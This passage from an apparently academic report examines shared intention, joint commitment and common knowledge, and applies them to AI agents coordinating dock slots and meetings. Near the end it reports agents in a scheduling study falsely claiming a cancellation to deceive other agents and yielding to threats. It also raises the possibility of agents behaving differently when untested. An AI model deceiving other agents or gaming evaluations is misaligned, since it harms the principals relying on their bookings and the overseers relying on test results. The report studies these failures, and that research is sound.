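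Bratman's *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (2022) uses this to explain his disagreement with Gilbert. He suggests that our everyday idea of acting together combines a rough understanding of what happens when people act together with a rough understanding of what they then normally owe each other. Gilbert describes these obligations in detail and builds them into her account of what happens. Bratman would keep the two apart, explaining the coordination by interlocking intentions and justifying the obligations, where they exist, by a moral principle such as Scanlon's. The two can still affect each other, since people who recognise an obligation may keep an intention they would otherwise have dropped.

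Bratman's test case is José and Marta, who agree to go to the bank. Gilbert holds that reaching it is still their shared goal even if both were insincere when they agreed. Bratman objects that their actual intentions would explain why the walk breaks down, and that a goal neither intends to pursue can't explain coordinated walking. This seems right as a point about explanation, and it fits how most participants in Michael and Butterfill's experiment judged the two hikers.

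But Gilbert need not be offering that sort of explanation. Smith compares being jointly committed to having promised. Someone has promised because of a past act that nobody has since cancelled, and the promise affects behaviour only through what people remember and believe about it. On this reading, Gilbert and Bratman are describing different things, and both may exist. A dock manager who wants to predict whether the carrier's agent will release its slot should ask what the agent intends, but who may complain if it doesn't depends on what the agent has committed itself to, or on what morality requires of the carrier.

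Bratman's theory may be the easier one to apply to software, because it identifies intentions largely by what they do: they rule out options, prompt a search for means and resist reconsideration. *Acting with AI* (2026) already draws on it to analyse legal liability when a person and an AI system cause harm through a multi-step process. Bratman's theory may require more than is necessary for shared agency. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, argues that creatures with beliefs and goals but no long-term plans, such as small children, can share agency, though only over short periods.

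### We-intentions and the we-mode

John Searle denies that shared intentions can be built out of ordinary ones. In one of his examples, people scattered around a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. In another, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Searle thinks the difference is that each dancer has an intention of the form "we are doing this". His *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) calls such *we-intentions* primitive, meaning that no combination of "I intend" states adds up to one. They include a cooperative attitude that he thinks reductive accounts leave out. Each we-intention is nevertheless in one person's head, and someone could have it while hallucinating a partner. Bratman objects that this leaves out the practical relations between the participants. It also means that a we-intention can't by itself create an obligation to a partner,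 since the partner may not exist. Searle's requirement would be hard for an artificial agent to meet because, according to *Speech acts and intentionality* (Lepore 1998), he holds that operations of the brain cause all mental phenomena. A developer therefore could not show that an agent had we-intentions just by showing that it coordinates well.

Raimo Tuomela also came to think that the collective attitude is irreducible, though he had earlier defended a reductive account with Kaarlo Miller. His later theory distinguishes acting as a private person from acting in the *we-mode*, as a member of a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the we-mode requires group reasons that all participants share. Bratman requires less, since he allows legislators from rival parties to pass a law together even if each finds the other's reasons unacceptable. An agent at the dock would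 have to release its slot because the group has reason to keep the dock moving, and not merely because its own principal gains from shorter queues. That requirement is hard for software built to serve one firm to meet. But the encyclopedia's *Notes to Shared Agency* contrast Tuomela with Searle because Tuomela describes we-mode intentions by their function, which would make the requirement easier to test. One could remove the carrier's private benefit from short holds and see whether its agent still released them.

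### Two firms that make creatures

Gilbert argues against Bratman with a story about a buyer called the Decider, or Dee, who wants human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up the steps to her house, play string quartets well, and play together nicely in their free time. Two firms bid for the job. The story uses *creature construction*, a method Bratman also uses, in which a philosopher designs an imaginary agent piece by piece to see which abilities each piece adds.

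The Bratman firm promises to use nothing fundamentally different from the parts that go into individual planning agents. Dee doesn't see why that matters so much, but she knows the firm's individual planners are excellent. The interdependence condition in its proposal catches her attention because the firm also says the creatures will keep control over their own intentions.

Dee sees a dilemma, because ordinary intentions fade and their owners can cancel them. If the creatures' intentions can't lapse in these ways, the firm has added something beyond ordinary intentions after all. If they can, one creature could find something better to do and leave the table on the steps. The firm's representative offers to add a moral sense but can't guarantee the results, because some moralists think that people are free to do whatever they want. A creature that adopted Ayn Rand's views might quit without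 asking permission.

The Gilbert firm's creatures understand joint commitments and can enter into them. Its prospectus lists the familiar features of such commitments and emphasizes the parties' obligations to one another. Dee thinks these creatures will be more reliable, but she worries that they will live in fear of each other's rebukes. The representative replies that they need not rebuke each other. If one falls behind, the others will help or encourage it when that works better than a rebuke, and they will owe it to each other to do so. Dee, who cares mainly about efficiency, signs with the Gilbert firm.

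### How serious is the stability problem?

Interdependence alone doesn't keep the creatures working. "Each persists if and only if the other does" is true if both continue and also if both give up. Interdependence can even make the arrangement more fragile. Suppose each creature independently has a one in ten chance of losing interest before the table reaches the top. If one creature's loss of interest also ends the others' intentions, a shared intention survives with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for two creatures and $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ for four.

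Bratman can answer that the intentions depend on each other for a reason, which may also keep them stable. He gives three such reasons. The parties may find the activity worth doing only together, as when a trip would be no fun alone. Each may need the other's help to succeed. Or they may have exchanged promises that morally oblige each to continue as long as the other does. Bratman can add that a rational planner doesn't reconsider without new information, so a creature that works properly won't abandon the table on a whim.

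These answers would protect Dee to different degrees. Two creatures that need each other to lift the table have no reason to go on alone, but either could still lose interest in the table. The norm against reconsidering protects her from a partner's whims, but not from the partner getting a better offer, because that is new information. Promises come closest to the insurance she wants, but they work only on creatures that take moral obligations seriously, and Bratman regards them as optional.

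Still, Dee's preference for the Gilbert firm doesn't show that her creatures need obligations. A creature that has entered a joint commitment can still break it by walking away from the table. Its understanding of the commitment and its disposition to act on that understanding keep it from doing so. The Bratman firm could make its creatures equally reliable by making them very reluctant to reconsider. If one of them left, the other would have no standing to object, but a buyer who only wants the table upstairs has no reason to pay for that standing.

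### One creature from each firm

Gilbert doesn't consider what would happen if Dee bought one creature from each firm. Agents from different developers could easily be in this position. The analysis here is original to this report and applies the two theories' conditions to an invented pair.

The Bratman firm's creature is called Bram and the Gilbert firm's is called Greta. Bram says "Let's take the table up", Greta answers "Yes, let's", and they start to climb. As long as both keep going, an observer couldn't tell them from a matched pair. Each does its share, adjusts its grip to the other's and helps when the other struggles.

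Suppose that halfway up the stairs Bram notices a card game on the lawn and decides that it would rather play. It expects Greta's intention to lapse along with its own, because that is how the firm described the arrangement, so it says "I'm stopping", waits until they have put the table down safely and leaves. Greta expected Bram to stay unless Greta agreed to let it go. It demands that Bram come back, and then rebukes it. Bram learns from this that Greta still wants the table upstairs, which may be a reason to return, but it doesn't think it has to answer the demand.

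If Greta wants to quit, it thinks it needs Bram's agreement, so it asks whether they can stop. Bram says "Fine", meaning only that it no longer intends to continue either, but Greta takes the answer as a release. If Greta left without asking, it would expect Bram to rebuke it. Bram wouldn't, though it might be disappointed and would have to change its plans.

This mismatch mostly disadvantages Greta. Greta keeps carrying when Bram would have been content to stop, and relies on Bram for something Bram never meant to give.

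Whether Greta's rebuke has any authority depends on whether she and Bram had a joint commitment. Gilbert requires both parties to express readiness for one. Bram's words sounded right, but Bram has no concept of joint commitment and was only announcing an intention. On the most natural reading, then, they had no joint commitment, and Greta's rebuke is sincere but mistaken. Gilbert's view that insincere people can commit themselves doesn't show that the words are enough, because an insincere José understands what he is pretending to be ready for. Bram is more like someone who repeats a vow in a language he doesn't know. If the words were enough, Greta would have standing to rebuke Bram over a commitment that Bram could not recognise.

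Greta might have another complaint if Bram knowingly led it to rely on help and then didn't help. Bram could then have violated a moral principle about assurance, but only if moral principles apply to Bram, which its makers did not guarantee.

The pair doesn't meet Bratman's conditions either. Suppose Greta, like Bram, intends that they get the table upstairs. Bram's intention would lapse if Greta's did, but Greta's is set to last until they finish or agree to stop. Only Bram's intention depends on the other's, so condition 3 fails. Bram's belief that the dependence is mutual is therefore false, and mutual dependence can't be common knowledge. Bratman's conditions are only sufficient, so the pair could still have a shared intention. On Ludwig's less demanding version, they have one for as long as both intend to carry the table by way of each other's intentions.

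They may be acting together even if they share no intention. In *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, Salomone-Sehr (2023) argues that people act together when their activities follow a common plan and the plan explains why they do. In his example, an authoritarian choreographer gives each dancer a part, and each dancer intends only to perform that part. Dee could direct Bram and Greta in the same way.

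Greta and Bram could have prevented most of the trouble by saying at the start that either could stop at any time by giving notice. Greta would then have expected no more than Bram was offering. Gilbert allows for background understandings of this sort. If Dee had wanted both to stay until the end, each could have promised to, and Greta could have treated the promise as a joint commitment while Bram, given a moral sense, treated it as a moral duty. The three agents at the dock could be as badly matched as Bram and Greta, since they all replied with the same words, and their booking logs wouldn't show the mismatch until one of them wanted to leave.

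### When the group is itself an agent

Sharing an intention doesn't make two individuals into a new agent. When a group does act as an agent, its members don't have to share its aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student whose research the United States funds to win the space race. If the country is an agent with that goal, the student is part of it, even though he only wants a career and a mortgage.

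*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a *collective agent* if treating its joint behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts that behaviour. This test does not depend on what the members think of each other. The paper makes the test precise with causal models, which describe how a system would respond to interventions.

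The test begins with a definition of a single agent. Let a *policy* be the rule by which something makes a decision, and let $U$ be a utility function, which scores outcomes. On their main notion of rationality, the thing is an agent with utility $U$ if, in every context $c$, its policy $s$ satisfies

$$s \in \arg\max_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{s',c}[U].$$

In other words, no other policy would do better on average in that context. A context here includes the policies everyone else follows. If $U$ gave every outcome the same score, any policy would pass, so they call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between some contexts.

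The next step is to replace a detailed model of the members with a coarser one, in which a single decision can stand for the whole group. Let $V$ be the variables in the detailed model and $V^*$ those in the coarse one. Let $\tau$ translate detailed outcomes into coarse ones, and $\omega$ do the same for interventions. The coarse model is valid if, for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ can translate,

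$$P_y(\tau(V)) = P^*_{\omega(y)}(V^*).$$

A coarse model of a group is valid if intervening on the members and then describing the result coarsely gives the same prediction as intervening on the coarse model directly. The group is a collective agent if its decision in a valid coarse model meets the definition of an agent.

Their first example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic learns to minimise its errors in predicting how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so neither maximises the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, it is valid to use a coarse model with a single agent that does maximise the reward. The actor and the critic form a collective agent without anything like an intention to work together.

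Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country may pollute. After changing how much the citizens liked pollution, they checked how well they could predict each country's choice by treating it as one agent. Under median voting, the average error, added up over the five countries, was 0.142, compared with 1.248 for always predicting the original outcome. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, a scheme that charges voters for the effect of their votes on others, the errors were 0.062 and 1.254. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the single-agent model did worse than the simple prediction, at 5.077 against 4.645, though much of that error may be due to chance. The simulation is only a proof of concept, but it suggests that a voting rule can make a country behave like one agent even if its citizens share no intention.

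A further result is that, under some technical conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies stay the same whatever changes around them. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results of this kind will help predict when simple AI systems might accidentally form a larger agent with goals of its own.

The three agents at the dock could pass the test without sharing an intention. Their combined bookings might respond to late trucks and new fees as a single scheduler's would, even if each agent looked after only its own principal's trucks. They could also share an intention and fail, for instance by repeatedly miscounting each other's holds. Either way, the retailer could not learn from the result whether it has a complaint against the carrier, because a model that merges the three agents into one decision has no separate debtor and creditor.

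## What the parties must know and understand in common

Gilbert and Bratman disagree about obligation, but both include *common knowledge* in their conditions. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who argued in 1740, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, that people can coordinate only if they all know what behaviour to expect from one another. But the modern definition, taken literally, is too strict for agents exchanging messages over an ordinary network to satisfy.

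### From what everyone knows to common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define common knowledge for systems whose members communicate by messages. They write $K_i\varphi$ for "agent $i$ knows that $\varphi$". An agent can know only what is true, and its knowledge depends only on the information it started with and what it has observed since. For a group $G$, they define "everyone knows" and its repetitions as

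$$E_G\varphi = \bigwedge_{i \in G} K_i\varphi, \qquad E_G^1\varphi = E_G\varphi, \qquad E_G^{k+1}\varphi = E_G E_G^k\varphi.$$

So $E_G^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows $\varphi$. Common knowledge is all of these levels at once:

$$C_G\varphi = E_G\varphi \wedge E_G^2\varphi \wedge E_G^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

A well-known puzzle shows why the higher levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own, so both know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, and if she were, Bob would see no mud. So she doesn't know that Bob knows at least one of them is muddy. If their father repeatedly asks each of them whether they can prove their own forehead is muddy, both will always answer no.

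Suppose instead that the father first announces, in front of both, that at least one of them is muddy. Both still answer no to his first question. Alice can then reason that if she were clean, Bob would have answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons in the same way, and both answer yes the second time. Each already knew that at least one of them was muddy, but the announcement let each know that the other knew it too, which whispering it to them separately wouldn't have done.

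### Two dock agents and an unreliable channel

In the *coordinated attack* problem, two generals on separate hills can defeat an enemy in the valley only if they attack together. They communicate by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", but won't attack without knowing that B received it. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, but won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived. A must then acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

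The dock agents would have the same problem if they tried to adopt the ten-minute limit through private messages that sometimes go missing. Take just the retailer's agent and the carrier's agent. If one releases its holds and the other doesn't, the first gives slots away, so suppose that each will start keeping to the limit only if it is certain that the other will too. Let $\varphi$ be "the retailer's agent has proposed the limit".

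| Messages that have arrived | What the latest one adds | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: only the retailer's agent knows $\varphi$ | None |
| 1 (the proposal) | The carrier's agent knows $\varphi$ | $E\varphi$ |
| 2 (the reply) | The retailer's agent knows that the carrier's agent knows $\varphi$ | $E^2\varphi$ |
| 3 (a reply to the reply) | The carrier's agent knows that the retailer's agent knows that the carrier's agent knows $\varphi$ | $E^3\varphi$ |

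Each message that arrives adds one level. After a hundred messages the agents have reached $E^{100}\varphi$ but not $E^{101}\varphi$, because the sender of the hundredth doesn't know that it arrived.

Halpern and Moses give a short proof that no finite level is high enough to act on if the agents want a guarantee. Suppose a procedure guarantees that the two agents start together or not at all, and that neither starts if no message arrives. Of all the possible cases in which they start, consider one in which the fewest messages arrive. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so it starts either way. Since the agents only start together, the other one must also start without the last message. But then they would have started with one message fewer, which contradicts the choice of the fewest. So they never start.

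More generally, when messages may fail to arrive, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. A clock that everyone can see still makes it common knowledge that it is five o'clock. No procedure can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. But with suitable odds of delivery, a procedure can make it very likely that both attack.

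Reliable delivery doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the agents may not know when a message arrives. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly two seconds, and both agents know this. The retailer's agent sends its proposal at noon. It can't be sure until 12:00:02 that the carrier's agent has the proposal. The carrier's agent can't tell how long the message took, so it must wait two seconds after receiving it, possibly until 12:00:04, to be sure that the retailer's agent is sure. Each further round takes another two seconds, and the agents never complete the series because it is infinite.

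A timestamp solves this if the agents share an exact clock. If the proposal includes the words "sent at 12:00:00", both agents know at 12:00:02 that it has arrived, and each knows that the other knows, and so on. But Halpern and Moses also prove that even slight uncertainty about timing, which practically all real systems have, prevents new common knowledge from arising. The result applies to people too. The muddy children don't take in their father's words at precisely the same instant, so strictly speaking his announcement never becomes common knowledge.

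### Public events and good enough beliefs

People and computers coordinate all the time, so they must be relying on something weaker than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses suggest relaxing the timing. If a channel delivers each message to everyone within a window of $\epsilon$ seconds, then an agent that receives a message knows that everyone will have it within that window, that everyone will know this within a window of the same length, and so on. They call this *$\epsilon$-common knowledge*. It is enough for actions that must happen within $\epsilon$ seconds of each other, but not for perfectly simultaneous ones. Copies of a database work similarly, recording a transaction at slightly different times and briefly disagreeing. At a dock with a ten-minute limit, a few seconds' difference hardly matters, so a post in the shared channel is public enough if every agent reliably receives and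 reads it.

Whether a software agent has "read" a message isn't always obvious. Halpern and Moses define an agent as knowing whatever is true in every situation it can't tell apart from the actual one. An agent never forgets if we count its complete history as its evidence, but it may forget if we count only its current state. An agent built on a language model might keep a separate session for each party it deals with, so the session in which it talks to the warehouse contains nothing about its agreement with the retailer.

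The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), relax certainty instead of timing. Let $B_i^p(A)$ be the set of situations in which agent $i$ gives the event $A$ a probability of at least $p$. An event $A$ is *common $p$-belief* if some event $F$ has occurred such that, for every agent $i$,

$$F \subseteq B_i^p(F) \quad \text{and} \quad F \subseteq B_i^p(A).$$

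Whenever $F$ occurs, everyone is at least $p$ sure that it has occurred and at least $p$ sure of $A$. So everyone is then at least $p$ sure that everyone is at least $p$ sure of $A$, and so on at every level.

Suppose the booking platform sends both agents a notice of the ten-minute limit, and each notice independently has a 95% chance of arriving. An agent that has received its own notice is 95% sure that the other one arrived, so it is 95% sure that both did. When both notices arrive, the agents therefore have common 0.95-belief that the platform announced the limit, even if neither agent replies.

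To see whether that is enough to act on, suppose each agent gains 4 if both keep to the limit, loses 6 if it does so alone, and gets 0 if it ignores the limit. If $q$ is the probability that the other agent keeps to the limit, the expected gain from doing the same is $4q - 6(1-q) = 10q - 6$, which is positive when $q$ is above 0.6. If each agent plans to keep to the limit whenever its notice arrives, $q$ is 0.95 and the expected gain is 3.5. In 9.5% of cases, however, exactly one notice arrives and one agent keeps to the limit alone. In larger groups, if keeping to the limit is beneficial only when everyone does it, the relevant probability is that the notices of all $n-1$ others arrive, which is $0.95^{n-1}$. This is about 0.63 for ten agents, just high enough, but only 0.599 for eleven.

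Adding acknowledgements can make this worse, as Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). His reasoning also applies to the dock. Suppose the retailer's agent proposes the limit by email, and both agents' software automatically acknowledges every message, including acknowledgements, until one is lost. Each message again has a 5% chance of being lost. An agent that receives no reply knows that either its own message was lost, with probability 0.05, or the reply was, with probability $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$. The first is slightly more likely, at about 51%.

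So if the retailer's agent gets no reply to its proposal, there is a 51% chance that the carrier's agent never saw it and won't keep to the limit. The chance of cooperation is at most 49%, below the required 60%, so the retailer's agent doesn't start. If the carrier's agent received the proposal but got no reply to its acknowledgement, it thinks the retailer's agent probably heard nothing and won't start, so it doesn't start either. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so neither agent keeps to the limit, however many messages get through.

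### Does coordination need common knowledge?

Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that such models are flawed because they predict that agents won't coordinate even when coordinating would be rational. He blames the models' hidden assumption that the agents have common knowledge that they are all rational.

The chain of reasoning at the dock depends on each agent being certain how the other reasons. Suppose the carrier's agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the retailer's agent simply keeps to any limit it has proposed, whether or not it gets a reply. Then the carrier's agent should start keeping to the limit as soon as the proposal arrives. If the retailer's agent knows this, it can start once it receives the first acknowledgement, even if it isn't that simple itself, so two messages are enough. Common knowledge of perfect rationality is an especially strange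 assumption to make about language models, most of which failed to choose the safe option in Hayler and colleagues' game with the light.

In another paper, *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) argues for the bolder claim that people never have common knowledge or any approximation of it, even when they look at something together. Suppose two people are looking at a three-metre mast. Neither can judge its height exactly by looking, so the first must allow that it looks slightly shorter to the second. If it does, the second must allow that it looks shorter still to the first. Enough of these steps lead to the possibility that the mast looks less than a metre tall to one of them, so it isn't even common knowledge that the mast is taller than one metre. Lederman also rejects the idea that something is public when people's minds are "open" to one another, because that would require them to have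 access to other minds as if to their own.

Daniel Immerman defends the opposite conclusion in *How Common Knowledge Is Possible* (2022). Richmond Thomason treats objections to common knowledge of this kind as a form of scepticism, which calls for a philosophical answer more than a technical one. If the mast argument works, it presumably also applies to software that estimates when others have read a message. But if Lederman is right about the other paradoxes, the argument would not prevent the agents from coordinating.

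Bratman could accept any of these weaker conditions. He uses common knowledge to help explain how people plan around each other, and a traveller who is 95% sure of her companion's intention can plan almost as well as one who is certain. His conditions are also only sufficient for a shared intention, so people who coordinate without common knowledge are not counterexamples to them. If he dropped common knowledge, he would have to say which weaker condition helps explain how people plan around each other, or agree with Ludwig that the right intentions may be enough.

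Gilbert can't relax the requirement of common knowledge as easily, because in her account it helps create the obligation. Public events suit her account best, since a shared channel does roughly what "Shall we dance?" does face to face. Common $p$-belief is harder to fit in, because an obligation either exists or doesn't, and a slightly more reliable network could determine whether an agent owes anything. She could reply that many ordinary obligations have vague beginnings. She would also have to require that every party actually expressed readiness, because agents can be 95% sure of an acceptance that nobody sent.

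Gilbert could accept that the agents can coordinate without common knowledge and still deny that this commits them to anything. But if joint commitment requires common knowledge and nobody ever has it, nobody has ever made a joint commitment. Gilbert doesn't think ordinary people go through infinitely many thoughts, and in *On Social Facts* (1989) she appeals instead to what idealised versions of the parties, with unlimited powers of reasoning, would conclude. That doesn't answer the argument about the mast, because perfect reasoners with imperfect eyesight have the same problem.

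A better answer is to require less. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, distinguishes the technical notion from an informal one that the philosopher Jane Heal introduced. Gilbert can require only that readiness be "out in the open" in some such informal sense, and let the parties' practices settle what counts. Similarly, in English contract law, an acceptance sent by post generally takes effect on posting, even if the letter never arrives, so the parties can have a contract without common knowledge of it. Agents could likewise have a rule that a reply counts as public once it has been in the shared channel for a minute.

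### Knowing the words and agreeing on the conduct

Suppose it is as public as anything can be that all three dock agents accepted "nobody holds a slot for more than ten minutes without confirming it". This means only that they accepted a sentence. They have a *common understanding* only if they also agree on what conduct breaks it. If $V_i(x)$ is agent $i$'s verdict on case $x$, "breach" or "no breach", then the retailer's, carrier's and warehouse's agents have a common understanding over a range of cases when

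$$V_r(x) = V_c(x) = V_w(x) \quad \text{for every case } x \text{ in that range.}$$

Common knowledge that they accepted the words doesn't imply this. It could even be common knowledge that their verdicts differ.

The carrier's twenty-five-minute hold was a breach whether "confirm" means a click in the software or a driver's acceptance, because the carrier's agent had neither clicked nor obtained a driver's acceptance. If it had clicked at minute nine while still waiting for the driver, it would have complied under the first reading but not the second. So agents can share enough understanding for a rule to settle the clear cases even if they would disagree about others. Requiring more than that for a joint commitment would be too strict, since people who make agreements rarely foresee every case.

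In several experiments, language models have judged whether a text complies with a written rule, and the results give a rough idea of how often their verdicts differ. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models from different developers judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of the responses, compared with about 51% if their verdicts had been independent at those rates. Gemini and o3 agreed most often, on 76.8%.

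The three models had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. Most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than mistakes. For instance, the models differed on whether a response that deliberately gives only part of the facts violates a requirement to be factual. But the responses came from a stress test, so a loading dock would probably produce fewer hard cases.

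*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) measures separately how much models disagree with each other and with themselves. Six models judged customer-support dialogues, mostly in Korean, against written rubrics. For models from different providers, the average kappa was 0.71 with English rubrics and 0.55 with Korean ones. Asking for a rationale before the verdict raised these to 0.78 and 0.64. When a model answered the same request three times, its kappa with itself was between 0.74 and 0.97, and at least 0.85 for five of the six. So most of the disagreement between models isn't random variation.

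Some of the disagreement comes from how literally the models read. In 36 cases, a client met the conditions for an exception but said so only indirectly. GPT-5.4 nano kept to the literal reading in about 90% of its verdicts, and the two Gemini models in about half. If the limit at the dock had an exception for trucks already at the gate, and a carrier's agent wrote "the driver can see your forklift", some agents would probably apply the exception and others wouldn't.

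A developer can't solve this just by finding out whether another firm's model is strict. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested five models and found that most tend to read rules broadly, but that the tendency varies with the rule as well as the model. The surrounding instructions matter too. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that 65% to 79% of rules, depending on the model, got significantly different verdicts when the judge model was given the full set of rules instead of one rule alone. The judge was almost always more lenient with the full set. Many of the large changes were in rules of style, such as "be warm", but one was in the rule that an AI system should act within an agreed scope of autonomy. So even copies of one model could read the ten-minute limit differently if one principal's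 instructions were three lines long and another's filled twenty pages.

The agents could reduce the problem by tying the rule to something in the software, for example by counting a hold as confirmed when its status changes to "confirmed". They could also compare verdicts on a dozen invented cases before accepting a rule, but agreement on those cases wouldn't guarantee agreement on the next one. If two agents have a 90% chance of agreeing on each borderline case, independently of the others, they have only about a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of agreeing on all of twenty such cases.

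Another solution is to have a single interpreter. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a system in which agents state their goals in ordinary language and one language model translates them into a fixed vocabulary. In the demonstration, a production agent planned to use 92% of a plant's peak electrical load from two to four o'clock, while an energy agent wanted to keep the total below 80% from one to five. Ordinary code compared the translated goals and reported the conflict before the batch ran. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the translating, so the demonstration doesn't show whether different models would have translated the goals alike. Part of the problem also remains, because each agent must accept the translation of its own words.

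### Scheduling a meeting

Judging a rule is easier than using one with others in real time. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues tested whether agents could schedule half-hour meetings for a professor. In one task, one to seven students each wanted a separate meeting. In the other, the professor wanted one staff meeting with one to seven teaching assistants. Free slots were scarce, but a single agent with all the information could have solved either task. A run succeeded if the agents agreed on the times and kept all earlier appointments.

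There were ten runs in each setting. In some groups every agent used GPT-5.4. In others, one agent, usually the professor's, used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents communicated in one of three ways. With *separate sessions*, an agent conducted each conversation without access to its others. With a *shared session*, it could see all its conversations at once. With *group messaging*, every agent received the same messages in the same order. These were the results for the staff meeting:

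| Messaging | Models | Success, 1 assistant | Success, 3 assistants | Success, 5 assistants | Average messages, 5 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | All GPT-5.4 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 242 |
| Separate sessions | One Opus 4.8 | 70% | 0% | 0% | 126 |
| Shared session | All GPT-5.4 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 237 |
| Shared session | One Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 204 |
| Group messaging | All GPT-5.4 | – | 90% | 60% | 10 |
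| Group messaging | One Opus 4.8 | – | 90% | 80% | 46 |

With seven assistants and separate sessions, the all-GPT groups succeeded in 20% of runs and the mixed groups in none. A shared session raised the mixed groups' success to 90%.

The mixed groups were therefore the worst in one setting and the best in another, and the professor's strategy seems to explain why. Opus usually began by asking everyone when they were free. With separate sessions it couldn't combine the answers, so the agents kept exchanging messages without deciding, or different assistants recorded different times. With a shared session the same strategy worked very well. GPT-5.4 more often proposed a time straight away, which succeeded if everyone was free but often failed otherwise.

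This makes the comparison hard to use as evidence about independent training. Unlike the other groups, the mixed groups contain two developers' models, but they also have a different model in one role, usually the most important one. Separating the two effects would also require all-Opus groups and groups with a GPT-5.4 professor and Opus assistants. The number of runs is also small, and a 50% success rate in ten runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

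In the individual-meeting task with separate sessions, the all-GPT groups succeeded in every run with one or three students and in 60% of runs with five. The mixed groups succeeded in 90% of runs with one student, 70% with three and 60% with five. The professor's agent tended to give out slots in the order students asked, and turned later students away instead of moving earlier bookings. The all-GPT pairs sent an average of 162 messages to arrange one meeting with one student, compared with 19 for the mixed pairs. The all-GPT pairs had usually booked the meeting quickly but then kept thanking each other and acknowledging each other's acknowledgements. By Halpern and Moses's count, such a long exchange might give them a hundred levels of knowledge about the meeting, when they needed only two or three.

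Group messaging removed most of this waste, but agents who received the same messages in the same order could still have different information when they wrote. In one example, Alice proposes Tuesday and Cara asks for Wednesday instead. Bob agrees to Wednesday before he has read Alice's latest reply. Alice sees that both others now seem to prefer Wednesday and switches, just as Cara changes her mind. Each agent starts its reply before the newest message arrives. Chugh and colleagues conclude that agents probably need shared norms about who should speak when. They doubt that training can supply these norms, because different principals will use different models and set them up differently.

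Missing terms caused failures too. When one assistant's agent kept making excuses, the others didn't know how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting, because nobody had told them. In group messaging, the all-GPT groups booked the meeting in at most 10% of runs, and the mixed groups in 30% to 50%. Some professors' agents booked it and then cancelled when the stalling agent objected, while others waited for the professor to decide. The dock agents' rule also doesn't specify who may excuse an overrun.

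### Judging one another's sincerity

Chugh and colleagues also had one agent falsely tell another that its existing appointment had been cancelled. The second agent often changed its calendar based on this claim alone, sometimes after noting that nobody had verified it. With two GPT-5.4 agents, the deception succeeded in every run, whether the professor's agent or the student's was lying. When one of the two agents was Opus 4.8, the deception succeeded in 30% of runs in one direction and 20% in the other. This difference may make Opus look better than it is, since the researchers had refined their prompts on GPT-5.4. In a few runs, agents gave way to pressure instead, such as a threat to report the professor for discrimination.

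Some writers expect independently trained agents to be worse than people at judging who is sincere. People share an evolutionary history, a similar psychology and long practice in dealing with each other. They can ask what they would mean by a remark, and many find lying uncomfortable. Two AI systems from different developers may have none of this in common. A delay before answering might indicate doubt in one system and only a slow server in another. If this is right, an agent has little reason to rely on another's "I agree", and a principal has little reason to let its agent do so.

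People are not especially good at this either. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), which pooled experiments with more than 24,000 judges, found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People usually trust each other on other grounds, such as past dealings, common acquaintances and penalties for lying. Agents could have these grounds too, but past dealings are limited evidence. If a carrier's agent keeps to the ten-minute limit on quiet mornings, it may still not do so on the busiest day of the year.

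Software could also provide evidence that people can't. A developer could let another firm test a copy of its agent in invented situations. If the copy kept to the limit in all of 300 trials, the firm could be 95% confident that its breach rate was below about 1%. That is better evidence than most people ever have about each other. But the estimate holds only if the trials resemble real use and the copy behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Firms may also be unwilling to share their agents, and the result could be out of date after the next update or a change in the principal's instructions. Access to the model's internal workings would help only if someone could interpret them. A third party that both firms trust could do the testing, but someone would have to pay for it.

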